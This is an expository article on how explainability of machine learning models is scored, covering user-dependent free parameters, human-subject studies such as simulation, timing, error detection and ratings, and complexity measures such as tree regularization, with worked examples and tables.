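# Measuring how explainable a machine learning model is: scores that depend on the user, and their free parameters

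## What must be fixed before explainability can be scored

An explainability score is a number meant to measure how well someone can understand a machine learning model or its outputs. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) use these scores to compare explanation methods and to choose between models. Some also build the score into training, so that a model learns to be understandable as well as accurate. Before computing a score, they must decide who is supposed to understand the model and what that person wants to do with it, and make several more technical choices.

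### Models and explanations

A machine learning model is a rule, fitted to data, that takes an input, such as a loan application's figures, and returns an output, such as a decision to reject the application. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error on examples with known answers. Some models are simple enough to read. For example, a person can follow a short decision tree to its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A deep neural network has far too many internal numbers to read this way, so most people need an explanation in addition to the model itself.

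Explanations take several forms. Feature attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, the applicant's income) a number for how much it contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, borrows its formula from game theory. A surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates the large one. LIME fits a surrogate to the large model's behaviour around one input. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) lists LIME among the standard methods. A language model can also write out its reasons in ordinary prose.

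LIME's surrogate explains one output, and its explanation may be wrong for a very different input. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls understanding a single output local and understanding the whole model global. A rejected loan applicant needs local understanding, while an astronomer who wants to know which features govern galaxy formation needs global understanding.

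### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations by how closely they match real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the intended task: doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or students sit a test after using a program that gives homework hints. The natural baseline is how much human-written explanations help people with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence available, but it is the most expensive because it takes experts' time.

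A human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Participants may pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Some experimenters also time the answers.

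A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses an easily computed proxy for human understanding, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a linear model. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that proxies are most appropriate once someone has validated them, for example in experiments with people.

A survey of 617 explainability papers gives reason to doubt that the field has kept to this condition. The survey, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), covered papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, which usually needs no participants, and 11% included a user study. The percentages are rough, because a language model did the counting and agreed with human readers on 88% of 25 spot checks, but the gap between them is too wide for such errors to explain.

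### Faithfulness, simulatability and satisfaction

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce persuasive reasons for a model's decision, with no guarantee that those reasons played any part in it. Researchers commonly test faithfulness by changing the input and watching the output.

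Simulatability is how well a user can predict the model's outputs, with or without an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the idea through an American defence research programme on XAI, which defined it as prediction from explanations. The simulator, which makes the predictions, may be a person or, increasingly, another language model.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues defined user satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, a feeling that may be mistaken.

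An explanation can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, with an online calculator supplying the right answers. After each practice case, one group read an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Another group read a real one, for example that this person will live long, so waiting pays off through larger monthly payments. The two groups' satisfaction with the software agent that gave the explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. On a later test without help, the readers of real explanations missed the calculator's answer by 2.52 years on average, and the readers of empty ones by 3.05. This test in effect measured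 simulatability, since the task was to match the calculator's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran simulation tests on five explanation methods and likewise found that users' ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

### The general form of a score

Most of these measurements fit one template:

score = S(model, explanation, user, inputs, settings)

The user is the person or group meant to understand the model, or a program standing in for them. The inputs are the cases on which the evaluator tests the explanation. The settings are everything else the calculation needs.

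Some scores have no term for the user. The depth of a decision tree, for example, depends only on the model, but choosing depth as a score assumes a user who finds deep trees harder to understand than shallow ones. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, wrote a general score as F(f, x, e, a, b, c) = s, where f is the model, x the input, e the explanation, and a, b and c are settings that the evaluator must pick. Their form also leaves out the user, which suits the faithfulness tests they studied. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, included the user by measuring the information an explanation carries about the model's prediction, given the user's background. An explanation that only repeats what the user already knows therefore scores zero, however faithful it is.

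A score can also enter training:

training objective = task loss − λ × score

Training minimizes the task loss minus λ times the explainability score, so a higher score lowers the objective. The weight λ sets how much explainability counts relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020) proposes an objective of this type. Its score is C − H, where H is the user's remaining uncertainty about the model's prediction and C is a constant. H is estimated from a user signal, a value attached to each data point that records how a particular user sees it. With this score, the objective becomes task loss + λH − λC. Since λC is the same for every model, it can be dropped, which leaves the task loss plus a penalty for being hard to predict.

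### The free parameters

A free parameter here is a choice that someone must make before computing a score and that no ground truth settles. The two formulas have seven free parameters.

1. The user. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. For such users a score that rewards smallness points the wrong way.
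2. The user's task. A decision at a hospital bedside allows little time for reading, while a scientist may spend hours on a model. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, the participants ranked criteria by purpose. They judged the joint performance of human and AI a primary measure for improving a model and irrelevant for auditing one.
3. The inputs tested. If users can guess the answer from the input alone, the explanation has little left to do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that people in an earlier image study often succeeded with poor explanations, apparently because they could recognise the picture. Baer and colleagues therefore used artificial curves about which nobody has intuitions.
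4. The point of comparison. This may be the user's performance without an explanation, or with an empty one. In the pension experiment the readers of real explanations had significantly smaller errors than the readers of empty ones (p = 0.0025). Against people who had read nothing, the difference in errors missed the usual threshold (p = 0.073).
5. The internal settings. According to Wickstrøm and colleagues, a faithfulness test has at least three, among them how many pixels to remove at a time, what to put in their place, and how to boil the resulting curve down to one number.
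6. The averaging over people and cases. When Baer and colleagues showed people fully correct explanations, mean accuracy in forward simulation was 69%, with chance at 50%. Few people were typical of that mean: some did very well and others stayed near chance. Counting the people who pass a threshold gives a different score from the same data.
7. The penalty weight λ, which exists only when the score enters training.

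### Why no ground truth settles them

Accuracy is easier to measure than explainability. A spam filter can be checked against test messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam, but nobody has a comparable list of correct explanations. For faithfulness, the main reason given in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is that researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the verdicts can vary with the task and the model.

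One way around this is to construct test cases in which the correct explanation is known in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this, and Baer and colleagues went further by simulating the classifier as well as the data, so they knew which part of each curve had determined the output. A real model trained on artificial data does not offer the same certainty, because it can reach high accuracy using features other than the planted ones. Knowing the mechanism also does not determine which user the score should be for. Even with a complete and correct account of a credit model, evaluators would still have to decide how much of it to show a rejected applicant and how much to show an engineer.

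Researchers have no agreed convention that fills this gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues found no consensus even on what counts as an explanation. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they questioned, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem in their work. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven earlier surveys and found the same names used for different measures and different names used for the same property. In a talk summarised in the report by Stumpf and colleagues, Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications.

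An agreed standard would be valuable because it would make scores comparable, but it would set the free parameters by agreement rather than discovery. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat each automated measure as a hypothesis and test whether it predicts how well people perform on a specific task. That could make the choice of some internal settings an empirical question, but someone must first choose the people and the task.

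### What a free parameter can do to a score

Some free parameters change the scores without changing how the candidates rank. The constant C is one of these, since adding ten to every model's score leaves the ranking the same. Taking the logarithm of every final score also preserves the ranking, but taking logarithms before averaging across users can change it. Suppose explanation A scores 1 and 9 with two users and explanation B scores 4 and 5. A has the higher average score, 5 against 4.5, but B has the higher average logarithm.

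Other free parameters change how the candidates rank. Wickstrøm and colleagues compared three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits, using a faithfulness test that replaces the pixels each method marks as important. Lower scores on this test are better. They varied only what replaced those pixels.

| Attribution method | Random noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
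| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation ranks last when the replacement is noise and first when it is blurring. Both replacements are common, so a researcher could report either result without being questioned.

A free parameter can also create a trivial optimum, a solution that earns a top score without making anything easier to understand. The model of Zhang and colleagues shows how in its simplest version, which predicts a label from one feature x as w₁x + w₀. If the user's uncertainty may not exceed a limit η, the weight must satisfy

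w₁² ≤ e^(2η) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in x that the user signal leaves unexplained. As the limit tightens, w₁ shrinks towards zero and the prediction approaches the average label, whatever the input. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on Finnish weather records, predicting each day's highest temperature from its lowest. At the extreme the model would forecast the same temperature every day of the year. No user would ever be surprised by it, and it would be useless as a forecast.

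The same example shows that rescaling the uncertainty H can change which solution is best. For these linear models, H is half the logarithm of a variance. Zhang and colleagues penalise the variance instead, arguing that using an increasing function of H only relabels λ and η. This is true for a hard limit but not for a penalty. The logarithm falls without bound as w₁ approaches zero, so if H is the penalty, any positive λ makes the constant forecast the best solution. If the variance is the penalty, a finite λ shrinks the weight but leaves a working forecast.

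## Scores measured on people, and why they differ between users

The most direct way to score an explanation is to show it to people and record how they respond. The evaluator can count how often they predict the model's output, time their answers, check whether they notice the model's mistakes, or ask how satisfied they are. Few researchers do this. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested a test on people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had run one. The share was 11% in the much narrower set of conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed.

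### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation measures how often a participant's answer matches the model's. In the bird-identification test of *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a participant could therefore name the bird correctly and still fail if the model had named a different one. Participants have to set aside what they know about birds and predict the model's answer, which some people find easier than others.

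Much of users' success at predicting a model's answers may have nothing to do with the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict yes-or-no answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed its answer to an altered question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

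The result depended heavily on how the researchers altered the questions. When they added a relevant fact, the explanation raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When another language model, GPT-3.5, wrote the new questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 54% with the explanation. When the new question overturned an assumption in the old one, accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than tossing a coin. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so the small gains and losses could be chance, but the differences in difficulty between the types of question are too large for that.

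Someone can also predict well without understanding why. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region that was supposed to mark what an AI had used to classify them. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Each person classified 20 curves with feedback and then 20 without. Accuracy on the second set was lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Worse highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who learned the task at all. When asked what the AI had used, some of the people who had predicted accurately described the wrong pattern, so they would have scored low on a measure based on their descriptions.

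### Response time

Response time can still distinguish a clear explanation from a confusing one when nearly everyone answers correctly. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that making explanations more complex had consistent effects on response time, and that satisfaction largely followed the same pattern. The effects on accuracy were less clear.

Response time also depends on how fast people read, how patient they are and how often they have seen that kind of display. A quick answer may even come from someone who skipped the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of decision support, assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data contradicted this. A time score alone would rate an explanation highly when people answered quickly because they skipped it, so evaluators need to check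 accuracy too.

### Detecting the model's mistakes

People deciding whether to rely on a model need to know when it is wrong, which is a different skill from predicting its outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The models behaved identically but differed in how many input features participants saw and whether participants could see the model's workings. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting for the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The transparent model would therefore score higher than the opaque one on simulation but lower on error detection.

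Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people detect errors in a language model's answers when given explanations. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems, which came from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. They were split into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's reasoning trace (the working it wrote before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

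Palod and colleagues measured false trust as a ratio:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Dividing by the number of wrong answers shown would be just as reasonable. The third column below does this, using rates implied by the accuracy and recall that Palod and colleagues report.

| What participants saw | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
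|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 43.9% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 47% | 60.4% |

People who saw no explanation did worst on the first measure, while people who read a one-sided argument did worst on the second. The argument persuaded them to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and the extra right answers kept the first ratio down. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of two percentage points is about two answers. The gap between 58% and 47% is more substantial. People who saw arguments on both sides did best on both measures.

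The evaluator also chooses how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues point out that people who blindly trust a nearly perfect model will be right most of the time, so every explanation would appear to work. To avoid this, they fixed the error rate at 50%, which is much higher than many users would meet in practice.

### Ratings and placebic explanations

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect. Shymanski and colleagues tested whether they can be used to tell a useful explanation from an empty, or "placebic", one. Their pension experiment had three groups of 63 people. One group read real explanations, one read placebic explanations and one read none. Everyone had seven and a half minutes for ten practice cases, then the same time for ten test cases without explanations. The groups were similarly inexperienced at the start, and very few participants called themselves experts.

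On the test, people who had read no explanation missed the best filing age by 2.87 years on average. Readers of real explanations did better, and readers of placebic ones did slightly worse. The difference between the placebic group and the no-explanation group was small enough to pass a statistical test for equivalence.

Participants also earned a bonus for accuracy, which fell by a quarter of its full value for each year of error and reached zero at four years. Readers of real explanations did significantly better than people who had read nothing when scored by this bonus (p = 0.036), though the same comparison had not been significant at the usual threshold when scored by years of error. Both scores used the same answers and differed only in that, under the bonus, errors of more than four years counted the same as a four-year error.

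Participants gave the ratings in a survey after the test. Readers of real and placebic explanations were equally satisfied with the software agent. The researchers could show neither a difference nor an equivalence between the groups in the other two ratings, which covered how well the practice section had prepared participants and how much the explanations had helped.

Those two ratings did tend to be higher among people who did better on the test. The correlation with test error was −0.39 for the practice section and −0.32 for the helpfulness of the explanations, compared with −0.07 for satisfaction with the agent. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that ratings reflect performance more than the quality of the explanation. Some of the correlation may arise because participants had already seen their test errors when they said how well they had been prepared.

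Other experiments also found that ratings are a poor guide to understanding. Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlighting. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated reasoning traces and their summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although people who read the full traces tied for the most correct judgements. Ratings are still useful for judging whether people will want to use a system, since they may not read a frustrating explanation.

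### Prior knowledge, role and purpose

Prior knowledge can change who benefits from an explanation. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) describes an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations of an AI's advice in a decision game helped only the less skilled players. Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces and summaries seemed most helpful to people who were familiar with a problem. Arguments on both sides worked best for people who doubted they could solve it.

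Some evidence supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's expectation that experts may prefer larger models. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) cites a case, described by Nada Lavrač in 1999, in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. This is only one case, and the doctors' preference doesn't show how well they understood the trees.

Role matters because people in different jobs ask different questions about the same output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of engineers handing a model to decision-makers. The engineers may supply a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. But the decision-makers want to know whether they can trust the data and how the prediction would change if they took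 some feasible action, and they cannot learn either from the list.

The right test follows from the purpose. A bank's credit model might have four kinds of user:

| User and purpose | A suitable test |
|---|---|
| Rejected applicant contesting the decision | Can they find an error in the reasons, or say what would have changed the outcome? |
| Engineer debugging the model | How many deliberately planted faults do they find? |
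| Trainee learning to assess loans | How well do they assess new cases later, without the explanation? |
| Loan officer deciding whether to rely on the model | How often do they accept its good recommendations and reject its bad ones? |

Forward simulation is not an ideal test for any of them. The loan officer, for instance, already has the model's output and does not need to predict it.

### What people say they need in different contexts

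*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, HCOMP 2022) reports a survey on which properties an explanation should have. The participants were 35 XAI experts, nearly all of them researchers, and 32 online workers who owned financial assets and had passed a short training exercise on what the properties meant. Participants rated the importance of 12 properties on a five-point scale, once for each of several contexts. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, while the workers all considered an AI that gives investment advice.

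Among the criteria, stability means that similar cases get consistent explanations. Translucence means that the explanation makes its limits clear. Completeness means that the explanation covers everything the AI uses, or applies to many of the AI's outputs. The table shows the three highest-rated criteria in each context. The ratings combine both groups, except in the first row, which only experts rated.

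| Context | Highest-rated criteria |
|---|---|
| Improving the model | Faithfulness, stability, showing uncertainty |
| Assessing what the system can do | Ease of understanding, showing uncertainty, translucence |
| Making a decision with the AI's help | Showing uncertainty, translucence, faithfulness |
| Adjusting how the system behaves | Translucence, showing uncertainty, faithfulness |
| Learning about the subject | Stability, faithfulness, ease of understanding |
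| Auditing the model | Faithfulness, translucence, completeness |

Some criteria mattered everywhere, such as faithfulness, which never averaged below 4.1. Completeness varied more, from 4.28 for auditing to 3.34 for making a decision. One expert explained that a person making a single decision mostly does not need to understand the whole system. The type of application made no significant difference to the experts' ratings, but with about seven experts per application, only a large difference would have been detectable. The two groups disagreed most visibly about personalisation, which the workers rated at 3.88 overall and the experts at 3.14.

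Liao and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation on each criterion, multiplying each score by the criterion's importance rating in the chosen context, and adding up the results. Even modest differences in these weights can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose explanation A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for ease of understanding, and explanation B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A's total is higher with the weights for auditing (4.28 for completeness and 3.60 for ease of understanding), at 5.65 to 5.38, but B's is higher with the weights for making a decision (3.34 and 4.07), at 5.33 to 5.04.

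These weights come from a survey that asked people about imagined tasks without having them use any explanations. Ratings of real explanations often don't match performance, so people's forecasts of what they will need may be wrong too. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments to check the rankings.

### Evidence that users differ less than expected

Some researchers have looked for differences between users and found few. Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, gave 58 people a quiz about office software and web browsers and asked how detailed they wanted explanations to be. Knowledge had almost no correlation with preferred detail (−0.07 for office software and −0.03 for browsers). For office software, more knowledgeable people tended to prefer simpler forms of explanation, such as short text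 (a correlation of −0.49). The study covered ordinary software rather than machine learning models, and it measured what people wanted rather than what they understood. About half the participants were students.

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) measured understanding directly, with a 12-question test on how an AI system worked. Before the test, 149 participants reviewed online comments that the system had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, with LIME highlighting the ten words that mattered most. Gender and previous experience with AI made no significant difference to scores. Older participants and those higher in openness, a personality trait associated with curiosity, tended to score lower, but age and five personality traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation. How well participants thought they understood the system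 had almost no correlation (0.014) with how well they did understand it.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they question the effort put into personalising explanations. Their result is good evidence against tailoring explanations to personality, but weaker evidence about expertise, because almost all the participants rated their experience of AI between 1 and 4 on a scale that went up to 10. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024) collected 165 findings about user characteristics from 31 papers on recommender systems, but found too little data on any one combination to establish an effect.

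These studies mostly compared lay people doing the same task, so they do not show that an auditor and a rejected applicant need the same explanation. Current evidence gives evaluators more reason to separate users by purpose and prior knowledge of the problem than by personality.

### Choosing a model by timing people

Lage and colleagues used response times to choose between models. They look for the model M that maximises

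p(X|M) × p(M)

where X is the data. The first factor measures how well the model fits the data. The second, called a prior, expresses a preference for some models over others whatever the data. Researchers who want a simple model usually write a formula for the prior, such as one that penalises long paths through a decision tree. Lage and colleagues measured it on people instead.

The first step needs no participants. The researchers trained 500 decision trees to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and kept only those that were at least 95% accurate. They did the same with census data, where the trees predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and the threshold was 80%. Accuracy above the threshold gives a tree no advantage, so a mushroom tree that is right 96% of the time is treated as being as accurate as a perfect one.

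Next, people look at a tree and the values of an input x, and work out which label the tree gives it. The human-interpretability score (HIS) for that input is

HIS(x, M) = max-RT − mean-RT(x, M)

where mean-RT is the participants' average response time and max-RT is a cap chosen in advance. If the average exceeds the cap, the score is zero. Averaging over a sample of inputs gives the estimate of p(M).

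Testing hundreds of trees on people would take too long, so a Gaussian process picks which one to test next. This is a statistical method that estimates the response time for an untested tree from the times for similar trees, and says how uncertain each estimate is. Two trees count as similar if they give weight to the same features. The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

μ − κσ

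where μ is the estimated response time, σ is the uncertainty and κ, which Lage and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose one tree has an estimate of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has an estimate of 24 seconds with an uncertainty of 9. Their values are 18 and 15, so the method tests the second tree, which looks slower but might turn out to be much faster.

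Before involving people, Lage and colleagues simulated the search with four proxies in place of response time: the average length of the path to an answer, the average number of different features on that path, the number of nodes in the whole tree, and the total number of features the model uses. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked far down by another, so optimising the wrong proxy could miss the model that suited users best. Computing the right proxy on a small sample of inputs could give better results than computing the wrong one on 1,000. This supports testing a few inputs on real people, although the simulation left out the variation between people that makes such tests noisy.

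The participants in the human experiment were machine learning researchers, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data. Average response times fell over ten rounds, each with eight questions about one tree. Practice alone probably did not cause this, because one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between trees. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data. None of the four proxies alone would have described both choices. With so few participants, however, the differences were not statistically significant, and machine learning researchers may read trees differently from other people.

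### The cap, the inputs and the decision boundary

The accuracy threshold determines which models people get to see. The cap on response time can change which model scores highest, although Lage and colleagues meant it to be high enough to exclude only outliers. Each input scores the cap minus the response time, or zero if the response time exceeds the cap. Suppose people take 10 seconds on one input and 50 on another with tree A, and 28 and 30 seconds with tree B. With a cap of 60 seconds, A scores an average of 30 and B scores 31. With a cap of 40 seconds, A scores 15 and B scores 11. The choice of inputs also matters, because a sample with more inputs like the first would favour A under either cap.

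For neural networks, Lage and colleagues adapted the score to use a surrogate, a small decision tree fitted around each input. This works only near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the network's output. Elsewhere, nearly all neighbouring points have the same output, so there is no pattern for a tree to fit. The method gives all such inputs the maximum score, max-RT, without testing them on people.

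If b is the share of inputs near a boundary and t is the average time people take on them, with no input over the cap, the total score is

max-RT − b × t

With a cap of 60 seconds, a network with half its inputs near a boundary and an average time of 20 seconds scores 50. A network with a quarter of its inputs near a boundary and an average time of 35 seconds scores 51.25, even though people take much longer to read its explanations. A network that gave every input the same output would have no boundary, so it would score 60, the maximum. The accuracy threshold excludes such a network unless always giving the same answer is accurate enough to pass.

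The rule has some logic, because a user can predict the output far from a boundary by assuming that it will stay the same. But a rejected applicant far from the boundary would learn only that no small change would have helped, and might reasonably object that this was not a perfect explanation. The human experiments did not test the rule, because they used only decision trees that people could read directly.

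### Averaging over users

Before working with researchers, Lage and colleagues ran a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tested a tree with medium path lengths on 33 people and one with long paths on 24. The long tree had a slightly lower mean response time (30.9 seconds, against 31.6 for the medium tree), but the medium tree had a lower median (26.9 seconds, against 30.3). These differences were well within the margin of error. Lage and colleagues gave up on the platform because responses varied too much, and a full run with samples of that size would have cost about $1,000.

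A larger sample would reduce the noise, but the evaluator would still have to decide how to combine scores from groups that really differ. Suppose an evaluator tests two explanations of a credit model on engineers and loan applicants, and measures how often each group correctly predicts the model's output. The figures are invented.

| Explanation | Engineers | Applicants | Average of the groups | Worse-served group |
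|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| B | 72% | 70% | 71% | 70% |

A has the better average score, but B does better for the worse-served group. The average depends on how much weight each group gets. If the evaluator weights the groups by size, A has the better average only when engineers make up more than about 39% of users. A bank is likely to have far more applicants than engineers, so B would also have the better size-weighted average.

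Accounting for the baseline can reverse the choice again. Suppose that without any explanation the engineers predict 90% of outputs and the applicants 50%. A then improves both groups by five percentage points, while B improves the applicants by 20 points but makes the engineers 18 points worse. A is now the better explanation if judged by the group that gains least. An evaluator who wants to protect the worse-served group therefore has to decide whether that group is the people who understand least or those the explanation helps least.

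Showing A to the engineers and B to the applicants would give an average of 82.5%, better than either explanation alone. The evaluator would then need to know each user's group and test the explanations separately on each group.

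## Scores that count how complex a model is

Counting a model's features or rules is much faster than timing people. This matters in training, when an algorithm may have to score thousands of candidate models. But each count measures difficulty only for someone who reads the model in a particular way.

In a decision tree, a node holds a test and a leaf holds an answer. The path length for a case is the number of tests on the way to its leaf.

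| Count | The user it suits |
|---|---|
| Features used | Someone who has to collect or check every input |
| Rules, nodes or leaves | Someone who reads the whole model, such as an auditor |
| Average path length | Someone who works through individual cases, one test at a time |
| Depth (the longest path) | Someone with a time limit that applies to every case |
| Concentration of feature importance | Someone who wants to know which few inputs matter most, but not how the model combines them |

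Suppose a bank's tree has three tests:

1. Is the applicant's income below $30,000? If so, reject.
2. If not, are the applicant's debts below $10,000? If so, approve.
3. If not, has the applicant held the same job for two years? If so, approve. Otherwise, reject.

Of ten applicants, five stop at the first test, three at the second and two at the third. The average path length is

(5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 1.7

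Another tree also has three tests, but every applicant goes through two of them. Its average is 2, so the first tree scores better. Among richer applicants, perhaps only one in ten stops at the first test in the first tree, three in ten at the second and six in ten at the third. The first tree's average is then 2.5, so the second tree scores better. The two trees have the same number of nodes, and the second is shallower whichever applicants are counted.

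These counts treat every test as equally hard, a poor assumption when a test can involve several features. *Learning regime-dependent governing equations* (2026), which fits trees with equations at their leaves, therefore caps the number of features in each test and equation, as well as penalising the number of nodes.

Two trees can also give the same answer to every possible input and still differ in size. A count may therefore reflect how someone fitted the tree as well as how complicated its predictions are. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) presents a way to find the smallest tree equivalent to a given small tree, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

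### Tree regularization

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, used average path length to train neural networks. A neural network has no path length of its own, so they measured a decision tree that imitates it. Their method, tree regularization, works like this:

1. Run the network on a set of reference inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, not to the correct answers. Then prune the tree by removing parts that make its predictions worse on separate data.
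3. Calculate the tree's average path length over the reference inputs, Ω.
4. Train a second, small network to estimate Ω from the main network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
5. Adjust the main network's weights to reduce

task loss + λ × estimated Ω

The second network is necessary because training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. A tiny change usually leaves the fitted tree as it was and occasionally alters it abruptly, so the true Ω doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight. The second network's estimate of Ω changes smoothly with the weights, so training can use it instead.

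The second network learns from examples, typically 50 or 100 at a time, that each pair a setting of the main network's weights with its true path length. Some settings are recent ones from the main network's training. Others are random or come from separate training runs without the penalty. As the main network changes, old examples become less relevant, so the researchers discard them and retrain the second network.

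Wu and colleagues chose path length over the number of nodes because a tree may handle most cases in a few steps and need complicated logic for only a few outliers.

### Accuracy against path length

Wu and colleagues compared their method with two standard penalties, L1, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, and L2, which penalises their squares. Neither penalty involves a tree. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

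On artificial time series, tree regularization reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while L1 and L2 needed more than 25. On records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, its AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher at path lengths of 2 to 10. It had a similar advantage on speech recordings at path lengths of 20 to 30. Some advantage was to be expected, because only tree regularization optimised average path length, the complexity measure used in the comparison. The results are useful because they show that some networks with much shorter trees still predict well.

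The table shows how much a stronger penalty lowers the AUC on the sepsis data. The path lengths are totals for five outcomes, but the table gives the AUC for only two of them.

| Model | Total path length | AUC for death in hospital | AUC for mechanical ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 94.2 | 0.733 | 0.878 |
| Network, λ = 70 | 61.0 | 0.736 | 0.881 |
| Network, λ = 2,000 | 48.2 | 0.723 | 0.834 |
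| Network, λ = 5,000 | 26.1 | 0.655 | 0.675 |
| Network, λ = 8,000 | 13.4 | 0.530 | 0.503 |
| Decision tree trained directly on the data | 76.2 | 0.702 | 0.851 |

A mild penalty shortened the paths by about a third without reducing accuracy, but the strongest penalty produced a network that did little better than guessing.

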